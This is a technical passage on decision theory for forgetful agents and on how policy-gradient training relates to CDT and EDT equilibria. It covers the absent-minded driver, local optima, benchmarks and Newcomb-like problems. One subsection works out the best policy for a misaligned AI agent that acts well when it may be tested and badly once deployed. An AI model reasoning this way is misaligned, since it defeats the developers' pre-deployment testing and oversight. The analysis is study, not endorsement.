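The driver's calculation so far concerns one act. Piccione and Rubinstein's paradox returns if he uses the same beliefs to choose a new policy for the rest of the trip.

Let α be his belief that he is at the first exit. If he switches to continuing with probability p′ from now on, he expects

α(4p′ − 3p′²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p′)

This is highest at p′ = (7α − 3)/(6α), or at zero if that is negative. A driver who has been following the best policy has α = 3/5, so he would switch to p′ = 1/3, which raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who followed p = 1/3 from the start would get only U = 1.

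He would not stay with 1/3 for long either. Under that policy α is 3/4, so p′ = 1/2 looks best to him, and once he adopts 1/2, 5/12 looks best. The revisions converge to p = 4/9, the only policy he would not want to revise. Its expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, so a driver who keeps revising his whole policy ends up worse off than one who sticks to his plan.

The trouble is double counting. Multiply his expectation by F = 1 + p, where p is the policy he has been following, and it becomes

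(4p′ − 3p′²) + p(4 − 3p′)

The first bracket is already the ex ante expected utility of p′, including the payoff from what happens at the second exit. The other term counts that payoff again. At p′ = p, the slope of the whole expression is therefore 4 − 9p instead of 4 − 6p, so the driver leaves too often.

If the driver reconsiders only his present act, nothing is counted twice, because the effects of a change at the first and second exits go into separate terms. Suppose he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first exit and with probability 2/5 that he is at the second. Leaving then has expected utility 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 8/5, and continuing has expected utility 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 8/5. Since these are equal, he has no reason to depart from the best plan.

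#### Is one decision at a time the right question?

The game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that it is the only one, because a driver at one exit can determine what he does there but not what he does at the other exit. Itzhak Gilboa went further and described the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to act first. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this game has an extra equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 2, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. A driver who has to treat both exits alike cannot achieve it.

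Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded that other ways of reasoning are mistaken. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead a driver to think that changing his action now gives him no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. An EDT agent would object for the same reason.

They also propose a test in which the driver, at each exit, runs a program that computes the rational policy. Before the program acts, he may type N to replace it with one that continues with some fixed probability at this exit and any later one. If his program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3, he calculates an expected payoff of 1.8 from typing N and 1.6 from keeping his program. Only a program that continues with probability 4/9 would give him no reason to type N, whatever the replacement.

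But the option to type N is a new action, and it changes the decision problem. Suppose the driver types N with probability ε whenever he has the choice. His expected utility is then

ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · ⅔ · [3ε + 2(1 − ε)] = 4/3 + ε/3 − ⅔ε²

This is highest at ε = 1/4, where it equals 1.375, so the option is valuable ex ante as well. Replacing the program leaves a trace that lasts until the next exit and works as a crude memory. The CDT calculation was right to favour typing N at least some of the time, and the policy of never typing it is not stationary in the enlarged problem.

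How a rational driver should reason is still debatable, but the slope of U does not depend on the answer. Gradient descent raises or lowers p according to that slope, whatever the driver thinks about his later acts.

### CDT equilibria are exactly the stationary policies

A policy is a CDT equilibrium if, at every information set the agent has some chance of reaching, every action the policy uses maximizes W(a | I). An agent that reconsiders any single decision will never strictly prefer to depart from the policy. In the same 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues prove that a policy is a CDT equilibrium if and only if it is stationary, meaning that it is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point of U.

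With the identity in hand, the proof is short. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions require a number κ for each information set such that

- ∂U/∂π(a | I) = κ for every action that the policy uses, and
- ∂U/∂π(a | I) ≤ κ for every action that it does not use.

If these conditions hold, moving probability from one action to another cannot raise U to first order. Every CDT equilibrium satisfies both conditions. At an information set with F(I) > 0, let κ be the largest derivative. Each derivative is F(I) times W(a | I), so the actions with the highest W have the largest derivatives, and both conditions hold. If F(I) = 0, every derivative is zero, so κ = 0 satisfies the conditions. Conversely, dividing the conditions by F(I) wherever it is positive shows that every stationary policy is a CDT equilibrium.

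For the driver at p = 2/3, the derivatives for leaving and continuing are both 8/3. At p = 1, where he never leaves, the derivative is 4 for leaving and 2 for continuing, so that policy is neither stationary nor a CDT equilibrium.

Every ex ante optimal policy is stationary and therefore a CDT equilibrium. So an updateless agent can carry out its policy while reasoning as a CDT agent with thirding beliefs, at least when it reviews one decision at a time.

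Piccione and Rubinstein proved this in their original 1997 paper, using the derivative identity as a step in the proof. They credit discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson for helping to shape the result. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proved a version for agents that respond only to their current observation. Her theorem does not require a finite tree. The agent may pass through the same state any number of times, provided that the expected length of an episode is finite. The theorem states that CDT with SIA would endorse every updateless policy in such an environment. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends CDT equilibria to games with several players.

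As Taylor noted, the converse of her theorem is false, because a CDT equilibrium need not be ex ante optimal. It need not even be a local maximum. In an example from the 2023 paper, an agent earns 5 if it chooses L on its first visit to an information set, R on its second visit and then X, but it cannot tell the two visits apart. The action C always yields nothing. Suppose the agent's policy is to choose C, and X if it ever gets that far. Departing from C only once earns nothing, because the reward requires two departures, so a CDT agent has no reason to depart. But shifting a small probability ε from C to L and R in equal parts raises U to 5 · (ε/2)². This gain is second order in ε, so the gradient is zero.

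#### An agent that may be in a test

In some of the problems in Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a developer tests an AI agent in simulation before deploying it. The agent cannot tell tests from deployment and does not remember earlier tests. One misaligned agent gets 10 if it acts badly in deployment and 1 if it acts well there. If it acts badly in a test, the episode ends and it gets 0.

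Suppose the developer runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. If the agent acts well with probability g each time, then

U(g) = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g)

The first bracket is the probability that the agent is deployed, and the second is its expected payoff if deployed. The best policy is g ≈ 0.55, worth about 2.43. An agent that follows this policy and forms its beliefs by generalised thirding thinks there is about a 70% chance that it is in a test. Acting badly is then worth about 10 · 0.296 = 2.96, the same as acting well.

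The agent's belief about which situation it is in depends on its policy, because an agent that acts well more often goes through more tests and is deployed more often. If it always acts badly, it never sees a second test. It then thinks there is an 80% chance that it is in the first test, and values acting badly at 0.2 · 10 = 2 and acting well at 0.8 · 0.2 · 10 + 0.2 · 1 = 1.8. So always acting badly is a CDT equilibrium too, although its ex ante value is only 2. If gradient descent starts at this policy, it stays there.

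### Networks with shared weights

The equivalence assumes that training can adjust the policy at each information set separately. Tewolde and colleagues work with tables that hold a separate entry for every action at every information set, and leave problems too large for a table to future research. A neural network shares its weights between observations, so by the chain rule the derivative of U with respect to one weight θ_k is

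∂U/∂θ_k = Σ_I F(I) Σ_a W(a | I) · ∂π_θ(a | I)/∂θ_k

CDT values still determine the gradient. But where the gradient is zero, gains at some observations may cancel losses at others, and a CDT agent might object to the policy at every one of these observations.

Suppose an agent sees a red or a blue light with equal probability. It earns 1 for pressing the left button on red or the right button on blue, and 0 otherwise. Its only weight sets a number p, and it presses left with probability p on red and p² on blue. Its expected utility is then U = ½p + ½(1 − p²), which is highest at p = ½, where it equals 5/8. The gradient is zero there, but a CDT agent would want to press left for certain on seeing red and right for certain on seeing blue. With separate weights for the two colours, the agent could earn close to 1.

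In this case an updateless agent free to choose any policy would also disagree with the trained policy, because that policy is optimal only among those the network can produce. A larger network can usually change its behaviour on red with less effect on blue. This brings it closer to the case the theorem covers, though how close a particular network comes has to be measured.

Even with separate weights, a softmax policy adds a complication. If each action at each information set has its own weight, the derivative of U with respect to the weight for a at I is

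F(I) · π(a | I) · [W(a | I) − Σ_b π(b | I) · W(b | I)]

The bracket compares the value of a with the policy's average at I, so training strengthens exactly the actions that CDT values above the average. The factor π(a | I) produces softmax plateaus. While a good action is rare, this factor is small, so the action's weight hardly changes, even though a CDT agent would switch to it.

### Observations that the agent never makes

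The factor F(I) has a similar effect on rare observations. If the policy never leads to I, all the derivatives at I are zero, and the policy can prescribe anything there and still be a CDT equilibrium.

This can matter even for an agent with perfect memory. Suppose the agent can stop at once and get 1, or enter a room where one button gives 5 and another gives 0. Consider the policy of stopping, and pressing the button that gives 0 if it ever enters the room. At the start, a CDT agent prefers to stop if it expects to follow this policy in the room. Once in the room it would prefer the other button, but it never enters. The policy is therefore a CDT equilibrium, although entering and pressing the other button would give the agent 5 instead of 1.

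A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, so every information set that the environment can lead to has a positive probability of being reached. But if the agent enters the room one time in a thousand, the slope of U in the probability of pressing the better button is only 0.005. As long as the agent presses that button less than a fifth of the time, entering has lower expected utility than stopping, so training makes it enter even less often.

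Rare observations also make it hard to judge from U whether training has reached a CDT equilibrium. In their 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues warn that when F(I) is close to zero, small errors in the gradient can correspond to very large errors in the agent's own calculation. In the 2026 experiments, an algorithm could stop once no change to the policy at a single information set would, to first order, raise U by more than one millionth. If the agent makes some observation only once in a million episodes, a policy can meet that standard and still lose the agent a full unit of utility every time the observation occurs.

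## Local optima that are worse than the updateless policy

Every ex ante optimal policy is stationary, but gradient descent can also stop at stationary policies that are far from optimal. In each of the three problems below, training can end at a policy worth 1 when another is worth 2. The problems differ in what the agent would have to change to get from the worse policy to the better one.

### A driver who should keep going

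Suppose the absent-minded driver now gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected utility is

U(p) = 1 − p + 2p²

The slope of U is 4p − 1. It is zero at p = 1/4, where U has its minimum of 0.875. If training starts above 1/4, it ends at the updateless policy, p = 1, where he always continues and gets 2. If it starts below 1/4, every step lowers p, and training ends at p = 0, where he always exits and gets 1.

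CDT endorses both endpoints, always exiting and always continuing. A driver whose policy is to exit every time can be certain that he is at the first exit, where leaving gives him 1. If he continues, he expects to leave at the second exit and get 0, so he leaves at the first.

This looks absurd. The driver knows the payoffs, and he knows that he would face the same question with the same information at the second exit. If he concluded that he should continue, he would presumably conclude it both times and get 2. CDT even endorses p = 1/4, the worst policy, because the driver then thinks there is an 80% chance that he is at the first exit, and leaving and continuing are both worth 0.8 to him.

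One reply is that stationarity is necessary for optimality but not sufficient. CDT endorses the best policy, but nobody has proved that it endorses only that policy. Piccione and Rubinstein report a related reply from Aumann, Hart and Perry, who held that an absent-minded driver can coordinate with himself only at the planning stage, before he sets out.

With this reply, the theorem still holds, but CDT doesn't determine what a driver who has no plan yet should do. In gradient training, the starting policy determines which policy training reaches. Starting at p = 1/2, where both actions are equally likely, is good enough here, but not on a longer road. Suppose there are five exits, and the driver gets 1 for leaving at the first, 0 for leaving at any other and 2 for passing all five. Then U(p) = 1 − p + 2p⁵, and any start below about p = 0.56 leads to always exiting.

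### Changing every visit at once

An EDT agent would not get stuck at "always exit", because it takes its present choice as evidence of what it does at every other visit to the same information set. The beliefs that go with this way of choosing are called generalised double halving. On finding itself at information set I, the agent gives each complete history h that passes through I the probability

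P(h | π) / P(reach I)

and gives every other history zero. P(reach I) is the probability of visiting I at least once, so a history counts once however many visits it contains. Under generalised thirding it counts once per visit. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, double halving gives heads a probability of 1/2. The name comes from the "double halfers", who think Beauty should keep that answer even if she then learns that it is Monday.

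The EDT agent evaluates a probability distribution α over the actions at I by supposing that it uses α at every visit to I and follows π everywhere else. It then averages the utilities of the histories, weighted by the double-halving probabilities. A policy is an EDT equilibrium if, at every information set the agent has some chance of reaching, no α does better than the distribution the policy already uses.

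The agent has not yet acted at I when it first gets there, so α cannot affect P(reach I) or the histories that miss I. U for the changed policy is P(reach I) times the EDT value of α, plus the contribution of the histories that miss I. A policy is therefore an EDT equilibrium exactly when no change at a single information set, however large, would raise U.

The driver always reaches his information set, so the EDT value of continuing with probability q is 1 − q + 2q². This is highest at q = 1, so always exiting is not an EDT equilibrium. But every q between 0 and 1/2 is worse than always exiting, so he has to make a large change to gain anything. Gradient descent only follows small changes, so it can stop at a policy that an EDT agent would reject.

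Sometimes the agent must also randomise. The earlier agent earns 5 for choosing L, then R, then X, and its policy is always to choose C. It would gain nothing by switching to L every time or R every time, but an even mixture of L and R is worth 5/4. This is why Tewolde and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper that checking single actions is not enough to verify an EDT equilibrium. It is enough for a CDT equilibrium, because the CDT value of a mixture is the average of the values of its actions.

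According to the same paper, every ex ante optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but neither converse holds. If the agent has only one information set, as the driver does, the EDT equilibria are exactly the ex ante optimal policies. If the agent is never absentminded, the EDT equilibria are the same as the CDT equilibria, because the agent visits each information set at most once and there are no other visits for EDT to take into account.

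### Two observations that have to match

The next problem comes from the 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues. An agent makes two choices, and by the second it has forgotten the first. It gets 2 if it chooses a both times, 1 if it chooses b both times and 0 otherwise. Unlike the driver, it can tell which choice it is facing. If it chooses a with probability x the first time and y the second time, then

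U(x, y) = 2xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

The slope in x is 3y − 1 and the slope in y is 3x − 1. When x and y are both 0, both slopes are −1, so always choosing b is a local maximum worth only 1. When x and y are both 1/3, both slopes are zero and U is 2/3. That point is a saddle, like the one in the earlier problem with a button in each of two rooms. With small steps, training ends at (b, b) if x + y starts below 2/3 and at (a, a) if it starts above.

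EDT does not avoid this local optimum. At the first choice the agent expects to choose b later, so switching to a would cut its payoff from 1 to 0, and the same holds at the second choice. An agent that treated its first choice as evidence about its second could avoid the local optimum, but the definition of an EDT equilibrium holds the rest of the policy fixed. The agent's two choices are like those of two teammates who cannot talk and would each switch to a only if the other did.

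If we increase the payoff for (a, a) from 2 to a larger number λ, (b, b) is still stationary. As Tewolde and colleagues point out, an equilibrium of this kind can therefore be arbitrarily bad compared with the best policy. However, training also becomes less likely to end there. If x and y start at uniformly random values, the chance of ending at (b, b) is 2/(λ + 1)², which is 22% for λ = 2 but only 0.02% for λ = 100.

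One remembered bit would be enough for our agent to coordinate by matching its second choice to its first. Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar example, in which an officer can see the battlefield but has no way to describe the enemy's position to the artillery. He may still be able to send an order to fire. Even if our agent had that one bit of memory, training could fail for a different reason.

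### An option that the agent never tries

Suppose an agent with a full memory can exit and get 1, or continue to a second decision where it chooses between 2 and 0. Let x be the probability that it continues and y the probability that it would then choose 2. Then

U(x, y) = 1 − x + 2xy

As in the earlier example of the room with two buttons, the slope at the second decision is zero if the agent never continues. If y is also below 1/2, the slope in x is negative, so always exiting is a local maximum. It is both an EDT and a CDT equilibrium.

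The matching problem behaves this way once the agent can remember its first choice. If its policy is to choose b first, and to choose b after a, it has no reason to try a. Since it never tries a, it has no reason to change what it would do after a.

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a proposal by Pierpaolo Battigalli that would exclude this kind of policy. Under this proposal, an agent that reconsiders its plan controls both its present act and its behaviour at information sets that the plan would never reach. Our agent could then compare exiting with "continue, then choose 2", and it would continue. The proposal would not help in the matching problem without memory, because the plan reaches both decisions, or in the driver's problem, because he always reaches his only information set.

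When training adjusts the probabilities directly, with small steps, it ends at "always exit" if x + y starts below 1/2, as it does for one in eight uniformly random starts. A softmax policy, by contrast, always gives continuing some probability. If training follows the exact gradient, y keeps growing and eventually passes 1/2, after which x starts to rise again.

In practice, though, the recovery may take too long. With one weight for each decision and very small steps, if x and y both start at 0.1, x falls to about 0.0035 before it starts to recover. If y starts at 0.01 instead, x falls to about 10⁻²², so low that an agent that learned from sampled episodes would never reach the second decision again.

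### How hard it is to find something better

An algorithm that always found the best policy would avoid these local optima, but finding that policy is NP-hard for forgetful agents. Tewolde and colleagues show that if payoffs range from 0 to 1, the problem stays NP-hard even when the algorithm may ignore differences in expected payoff of up to about 1/8. It also stays NP-hard without absentmindedness, for trees only three moves deep with three actions at each information set. The matching problem is a small example of such a tree.

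Settling for a good stationary policy does not avoid the difficulty. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any CDT equilibrium reaches a given value of U. This follows because the best policy is itself a CDT equilibrium.

Finding some CDT equilibrium, whatever its value, is easier. This problem is complete for the class CLS ("continuous local search"), meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. CLS consists of problems where one can improve a continuous quantity step by step until no small step helps. A solution always exists, and the difficulty is in finding it. A CLS problem cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

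Researchers know of no efficient algorithm for CLS-complete problems. This is compatible with gradient descent finding approximately stationary policies in polynomial time, because the two results concern different levels of precision. Gradient descent is efficient for a tolerance such as one in a thousand, but each further decimal place can multiply the number of steps. The CLS result concerns tolerances so fine that the number of decimal places grows with the size of the problem.

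EDT equilibria are harder to find. To check whether a policy is one, an algorithm has to maximise a polynomial over every mixture of actions at an information set. Tewolde and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find even a coarse approximation if the number of actions is unlimited. If the number of actions has a fixed limit, an efficient algorithm can find a coarse approximation.

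### Results on 61 test problems

The 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues provides some evidence of how often training ends at a bad policy in problems of practical interest, which worst-case proofs do not establish. It covers three families of problems. The simulation problems are variations on the earlier example of an agent that cannot tell tests from deployment. In the subgroup problems, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates and must forget every unsuitable one it has examined, as a privacy rule might require. The third family is randomly generated trees. The largest problems have more than 20 million nodes.

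The researchers ran each gradient-based algorithm from 12 random starting policies and reported the median run. They counted a run as converged once it met the first-order tolerance of 10⁻⁶ described earlier, and stopped other runs after 6,000 iterations or, for most problems, four hours.

They compared projected gradient descent with AMSGrad, a version of gradient descent that adapts its step size to past gradients, and with regret matching. For each action at an information set, regret matching keeps a running total of how far the action's derivative has exceeded the policy's average there. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero after each step. They used Gurobi, the commercial solver that guarantees global optima, as a check.

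| Algorithm | Converged (% of problems) | Best value of the eight algorithms tested (% of problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Projected gradient descent | 72.1 | 44.3 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4 | 60.7 |
| Regret matching | 83.6 | 70.5 |
| RM+ | 90.2 | 70.5 |

If anything, the comparison favours the gradient methods, because the researchers tried four step sizes for gradient descent and 27 settings for AMSGrad and kept the best for each problem, while regret matching has nothing to tune.

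In the main results, Gurobi proved the optimal value for six problems, and the stationary policies found by the gradient-based algorithms reached it in all six. But these were all small simulation or subgroup problems, and the algorithms did worse on random problems in the full results. On one with about 12,000 nodes, Gurobi proved an optimum of 1.00, while the median run of gradient descent reached 0.97. On another with about 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time after finding a policy worth 0.69. Gradient descent reached 0.55, and AMSGrad and regret matching reached 0.65.

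Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem where all the gradient-based algorithms can do arbitrarily badly. Any polynomial in a probability x can be the expected utility of some forgetful agent, and they chose

U(x) = (xᵏ − ε)² / ε

At x = 0 this equals ε, and at x = 1 it equals (1 − ε)²/ε. With ε = 0.1, the two values are 0.1 and 8.1. U decreases from x = 0 until x = ε^(1/k), so any run that starts in that interval ends at 0. The interval covers 10% of the possible starting points for k = 1, 79% for k = 10 and 98% for k = 100. Choosing a small enough ε and then a large enough k makes the end point as bad as one likes and almost certain to be reached.

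Regret matching can also end at a poor policy, because its first step is so large. If U(x) = 16x²(1 − x)², the best policy is x = 1/2, with utility 1, and gradient descent reaches it from nearby starting points. Regret matching jumps straight to x = 0 or x = 1 unless it starts exactly at 1/2. Both policies have utility 0 and are stationary, so it stays there. For a different polynomial, gradient descent gets stuck at a poor local maximum while regret matching jumps to the best policy.

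### Learners that miss good memoryless policies

The benchmark gives each algorithm the exact gradient, whereas a reinforcement learner has to work from samples. Recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learners without memory often miss good policies. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) studied an agent in a grid of four cells with a goal in the bottom right corner. The agent cannot see where it is, but it can use a step to test whether it is in the left or the right column. It forgets the answer as soon as it moves.

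The researchers also gave the agent a small reward for each test. Over the range of rewards they studied, the best deterministic policy is to test before every move, then go right from the left column and down from the right column. They trained six algorithms, 100 times for each of 100 test rewards, and none found this policy reliably. The most common result was a policy that always made the same move, which never reaches the goal from some cells.

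The researchers then fixed the test reward at 0.5 and tried hundreds of settings, including several standard aids to exploration. Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, found the best memoryless policy in 3% of runs, and found the best policy in 50% when it could see its position. In a separate task where the agent's moves did not affect what came next, so lacking memory did no harm, the algorithms succeeded consistently. Kohler and colleagues conclude that the missing information is the main obstacle, and they cite Michael Littman's 1994 proof that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard.

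But not all of these failures are local maxima of U. If the agent may randomise, always moving right is not even stationary, since a small probability of moving down would eventually bring the agent to the goal from the upper cells. For some test rewards, a random mixture of right and down beats every deterministic policy. The policy gradient algorithms searched among such mixtures, and the researchers then converted the learned policies into deterministic ones. Q-learning doesn't follow the gradient of U at all. The experiment is good evidence that forgetting makes learning harder, but it does not show how often gradient descent on the loss ends in a poor local optimum.

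### What restarts, exploration and broad starts repair

The simplest remedy is to train several times from different starting policies and keep the best result. If training adjusts the probabilities directly from uniformly random starts, the chance of ending at the worse policy is 1/4 for the driver with two exits, 2/9 for the matching problem and 1/8 for the exit problem. The chance that 12 independent runs all end there is below one in ten million for each of these problems, but for the polynomial with ε = 0.1 and k = 100, that chance is about 76%.

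Restarts also become less useful as problems grow. Suppose one policy handles 50 unrelated copies of the matching problem, and its utility is the sum of its payoffs. The best policy earns 100. A random start gets all 50 right with probability (7/9)⁵⁰, or about three in a million. A typical run gets about 11 copies wrong and earns about 89, and the best of 12 runs will not be much better.

Exploration means making the agent try every action with some minimum probability. This fixes the exit problem. If the agent continues with probability at least ε, the slope in y is at least 2ε, so the agent learns to choose 2 and then has a reason to continue more often. A little exploration does not fix the other two problems. In the driver problem, the minimum probability must exceed 1/4 before the slope at "always exit" turns positive, and in the matching problem it must exceed 1/3. An engineer could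 start with that much exploration and reduce it later, but would have to know that the problem required it.

Another remedy is to begin some episodes partway through, so that the agent practises decisions it would otherwise rarely face. If the agent has a full memory and separate weights for every decision, and training gives every decision some positive probability, then every stationary policy is optimal. This is because, at a stationary policy, the agent must make the best choice at every final decision. Given those choices, it must also make the best choice at every decision just before them, and so on back to the start.

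Forgetful agents have no such guarantee. The driver with payoffs 1, 0 and 2 leaves "always exit" if more than a third of his training episodes begin at the second exit. In the matching problem, some episodes can begin after a first choice that the engineer has set to a or b with equal probability. The agent then leaves (b, b) only if these episodes make up more than two thirds of the total.

Starting episodes elsewhere also changes the objective. The original driver, whose payoffs are 0, 4 and 1, does best by continuing with probability 2/3. If a third of his episodes begin at the second exit, training leads him to continue with probability 5/12. That policy has an expected payoff of 1.15 on the real journey, compared with 1.33 for the best one. An engineer who uses varied starting points to escape a local optimum should therefore finish training with episodes that begin where the real ones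 do.

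## When the environment responds to the policy: the part of the gradient that is often left out

Until now, every chance step has had a fixed probability, so the policy could affect the outcome only through the agent's actions. In a policy-dependent environment, the policy also affects the outcome directly. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they behave the same around it every day, and the careful days look better because there are fewer accidents. But if a manufacturer then sells a whole fleet of careful cars, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them, and journeys take much longer. The experiment correctly measured the effect of careful acts, but it didn't measure how other drivers would respond to a careful policy.

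Bell and colleagues' formal model, the Newcomblike decision process, allows the environment to respond to the policy in any way. It is therefore broader than a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower makes its best reply. Human drivers, for example, often don't make their best reply. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomblike, because most of what happens to a car depends on what it does and not on its reputation.

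### The two parts of the gradient

Let the product of the chance steps depend on the policy's weights θ, and write it as C(h, θ). Then

P(h | θ) = C(h, θ) · Π_t π_θ(a_t | I_t)

The derivation of the score-function gradient goes through as before, except that the gradient of log C no longer vanishes:

∇U(θ) = E[ u(h) · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | I_t) ] + E[ u(h) · ∇ log C(h, θ) ]

The first expectation is the score-function part, which REINFORCE estimates. The second is the environment-response term. (If the utility of a given history also depends on θ, the response term includes E[∇u(h, θ)] as well.)

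For a single decision, let R(a, π) be the expected payoff of action a when the agent's policy is π. The same split is then just the product rule:

∇U = Σ_a ∇π(a) · R(a, π) + Σ_a π(a) · ∇R(a, π)

The first sum shifts probability between actions while their payoffs stay fixed. The second counts how the payoffs themselves change.

### Newcomb's problem, term by term

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability p. One-boxing is therefore worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 5 + 10p, so

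U(p) = p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| p | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | U(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing, yet U rises from each row to the next. The slope of U has these two parts:

- score-function part: 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5
- environment-response term: p · 10 + (1 − p) · 10 = +10

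The terms of the gradient add up to +5. Ordinary REINFORCE follows only the −5 term, so it learns to two-box while U falls. Suppose a single weight sets p through the logistic function, and the step size is 0.1. Then about 50 average updates turn a policy that one-boxes 90% of the time into one that two-boxes 90% of the time. U falls from 9.5 to 5.5, and training continues towards the worst policy, p = 0.

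A baseline doesn't help, since it leaves the average update unchanged. It can even hide the problem, because the mean reward falls as p falls, and a baseline that tracks the mean subtracts this decline from every update.

A CDT agent, which takes the contents of the box as fixed, would also calculate a difference of −5. The proof that stationary policies and CDT equilibria coincide relied on constant chance probabilities, and here the two come apart. The only CDT equilibrium is to two-box, and the only stationary policy of U is to one-box. (Two-boxing is also what Bell and colleagues call ratifiable, meaning that its acts are best given that the agent follows it.)

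Some versions of Newcomb's problem have no response term. Suppose the predictor foresees the act itself, including the outcome of any coin the agent tosses, and is right 90% of the time. Then one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing is worth 5 + 1 = 6, whatever p is, so U = 6 + 3p and the score-function part alone gives the correct slope of +3. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They think their own version is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while others know the probabilities from its source code.

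#### When the omission matters

Leaving out the response term does not always change where training ends. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, an agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death has predicted the agent's policy and waits in one of the cities. Suppose the agent stays with probability d, Death is independently in Damascus with probability d, and surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. Then U = 20d(1 − d), with slope 20 − 40d. The score-function part is 10 − 20d, half of the total, so REINFORCE moves half as fast but still ends at the best policy, d = 1/2. The two halves are equal because swapping the agent's choice with Death's leaves the payoff unchanged. Newcomb's problem lacks this symmetry, since taking both boxes when predicted to take one pays 15, while taking one when predicted to take both pays 0.

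In other cases, leaving out this part of the gradient does much more damage than the score-function part would suggest. Bell and colleagues describe a problem in which action A pays 1 and action B pays 0, but both lose 100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of A. The best policy is p = 0.505, worth about 0.50. The score-function part of the gradient is +1 at every p, so ordinary REINFORCE goes to p = 1, which is worth −24.

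Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, ran standard algorithms in environments of this kind. In one of them, called Tempting Button, a quarter of the rooms contain a button. The agent gets 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without a button, the environment simulates the agent to see what it would do if there were one. The agent gets −1 if the simulation pushes and 1 if it doesn't. If the agent pushes with probability x whenever it sees a button, its average reward per turn is

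0.25(2x − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2x) = 0.5 − x

The slope is −1, the sum of a score-function part of +0.5 and a response term of −1.5. Never pushing is therefore best and earns 0.5. Over 100,000 steps, A2C, a policy gradient method with a critic, averaged −0.498, almost exactly what an agent earns by always pushing. PPO averaged −0.242. Two algorithms that learn action values, Q-learning and DQN, averaged −0.449 and −0.467.

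Alexander and colleagues argue that agents need to reflect on their own hypothetical behaviour to do well across many such environments. But in this one, the simple rule of never pushing would earn 0.5 without any reflection. The rule is hard to learn because the environment discards the simulation after using it, so the simulated push never enters the data from which the algorithm learns.

### Three ways to include the response term

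#### Differentiate through the predictor

If an engineer knows how the forecast depends on the policy, she can calculate the response term directly. Let f(p) be the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. The agent gets 10 if the box is full and another 5 if it two-boxes, so

U(p) = 10f(p) + 5(1 − p)

and the slope is 10f′(p) − 5. In Bell and colleagues' version f(p) = p, which gives +5. She can also estimate the response term from sampled episodes, by multiplying the utility of each episode by the gradient of the log-probability of the forecast.

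The outcome of training also depends heavily on the kind of predictor. Suppose the predictor runs the policy three times and predicts the majority choice. Then f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, and the slope is 60p(1 − p) − 5. Training that starts below p ≈ 0.09 ends at always two-boxing, which is worth 5, while training that starts above that point ends at p ≈ 0.91, which is worth about 10.2. The second outcome is slightly better than always one-boxing because the agent can sometimes take both boxes without changing the majority.

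If the predictor instead calculates p exactly and fills the box only when p is greater than ½, f is flat on both sides of the threshold, so the gradient is −5 on both. Starting from p = 0.9, training lowers p and U rises from 10.5 to nearly 12.5. The next step takes p past the threshold and U drops to about 2.5. Training then continues to p = 0, where U is 5. No policy is optimal, because for any p above ½, a value slightly closer to ½ gives a higher U. Bell and colleagues think that such jumps will be rare in practice. Even someone with the agent's source code may be unable to calculate its exact probabilities, and if a predictor estimates them by sampling, its chance of filling the box changes continuously with p.

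#### Count the simulation as an action

A predictor can produce f(p) = p by running the policy once and copying the choice that comes out. In that case the engineer doesn't need a formula for the predictor. She can record the simulated choice as one of the agent's own actions and apply the ordinary score-function formula to both choices. There are four possible histories:

- The simulation and the agent both one-box. This has probability p², utility 10 and score 2/p, and contributes 20p.
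- The simulation one-boxes and the agent two-boxes. This has probability p(1 − p), utility 15 and score 1/p − 1/(1 − p), and contributes 15(1 − p) − 15p.
- The simulation two-boxes and the agent one-boxes. The utility is 0, so this contributes nothing.
- Both two-box. This has probability (1 − p)², utility 5 and score −2/(1 − p), and contributes −10(1 − p).

The contributions add up to 5, the full slope. The absent-minded driver's gradient had the same structure, because he also used one probability at two decisions. Cooper and colleagues similarly observe that anything in the environment whose policy always equals the agent's is effectively a copy of the agent.

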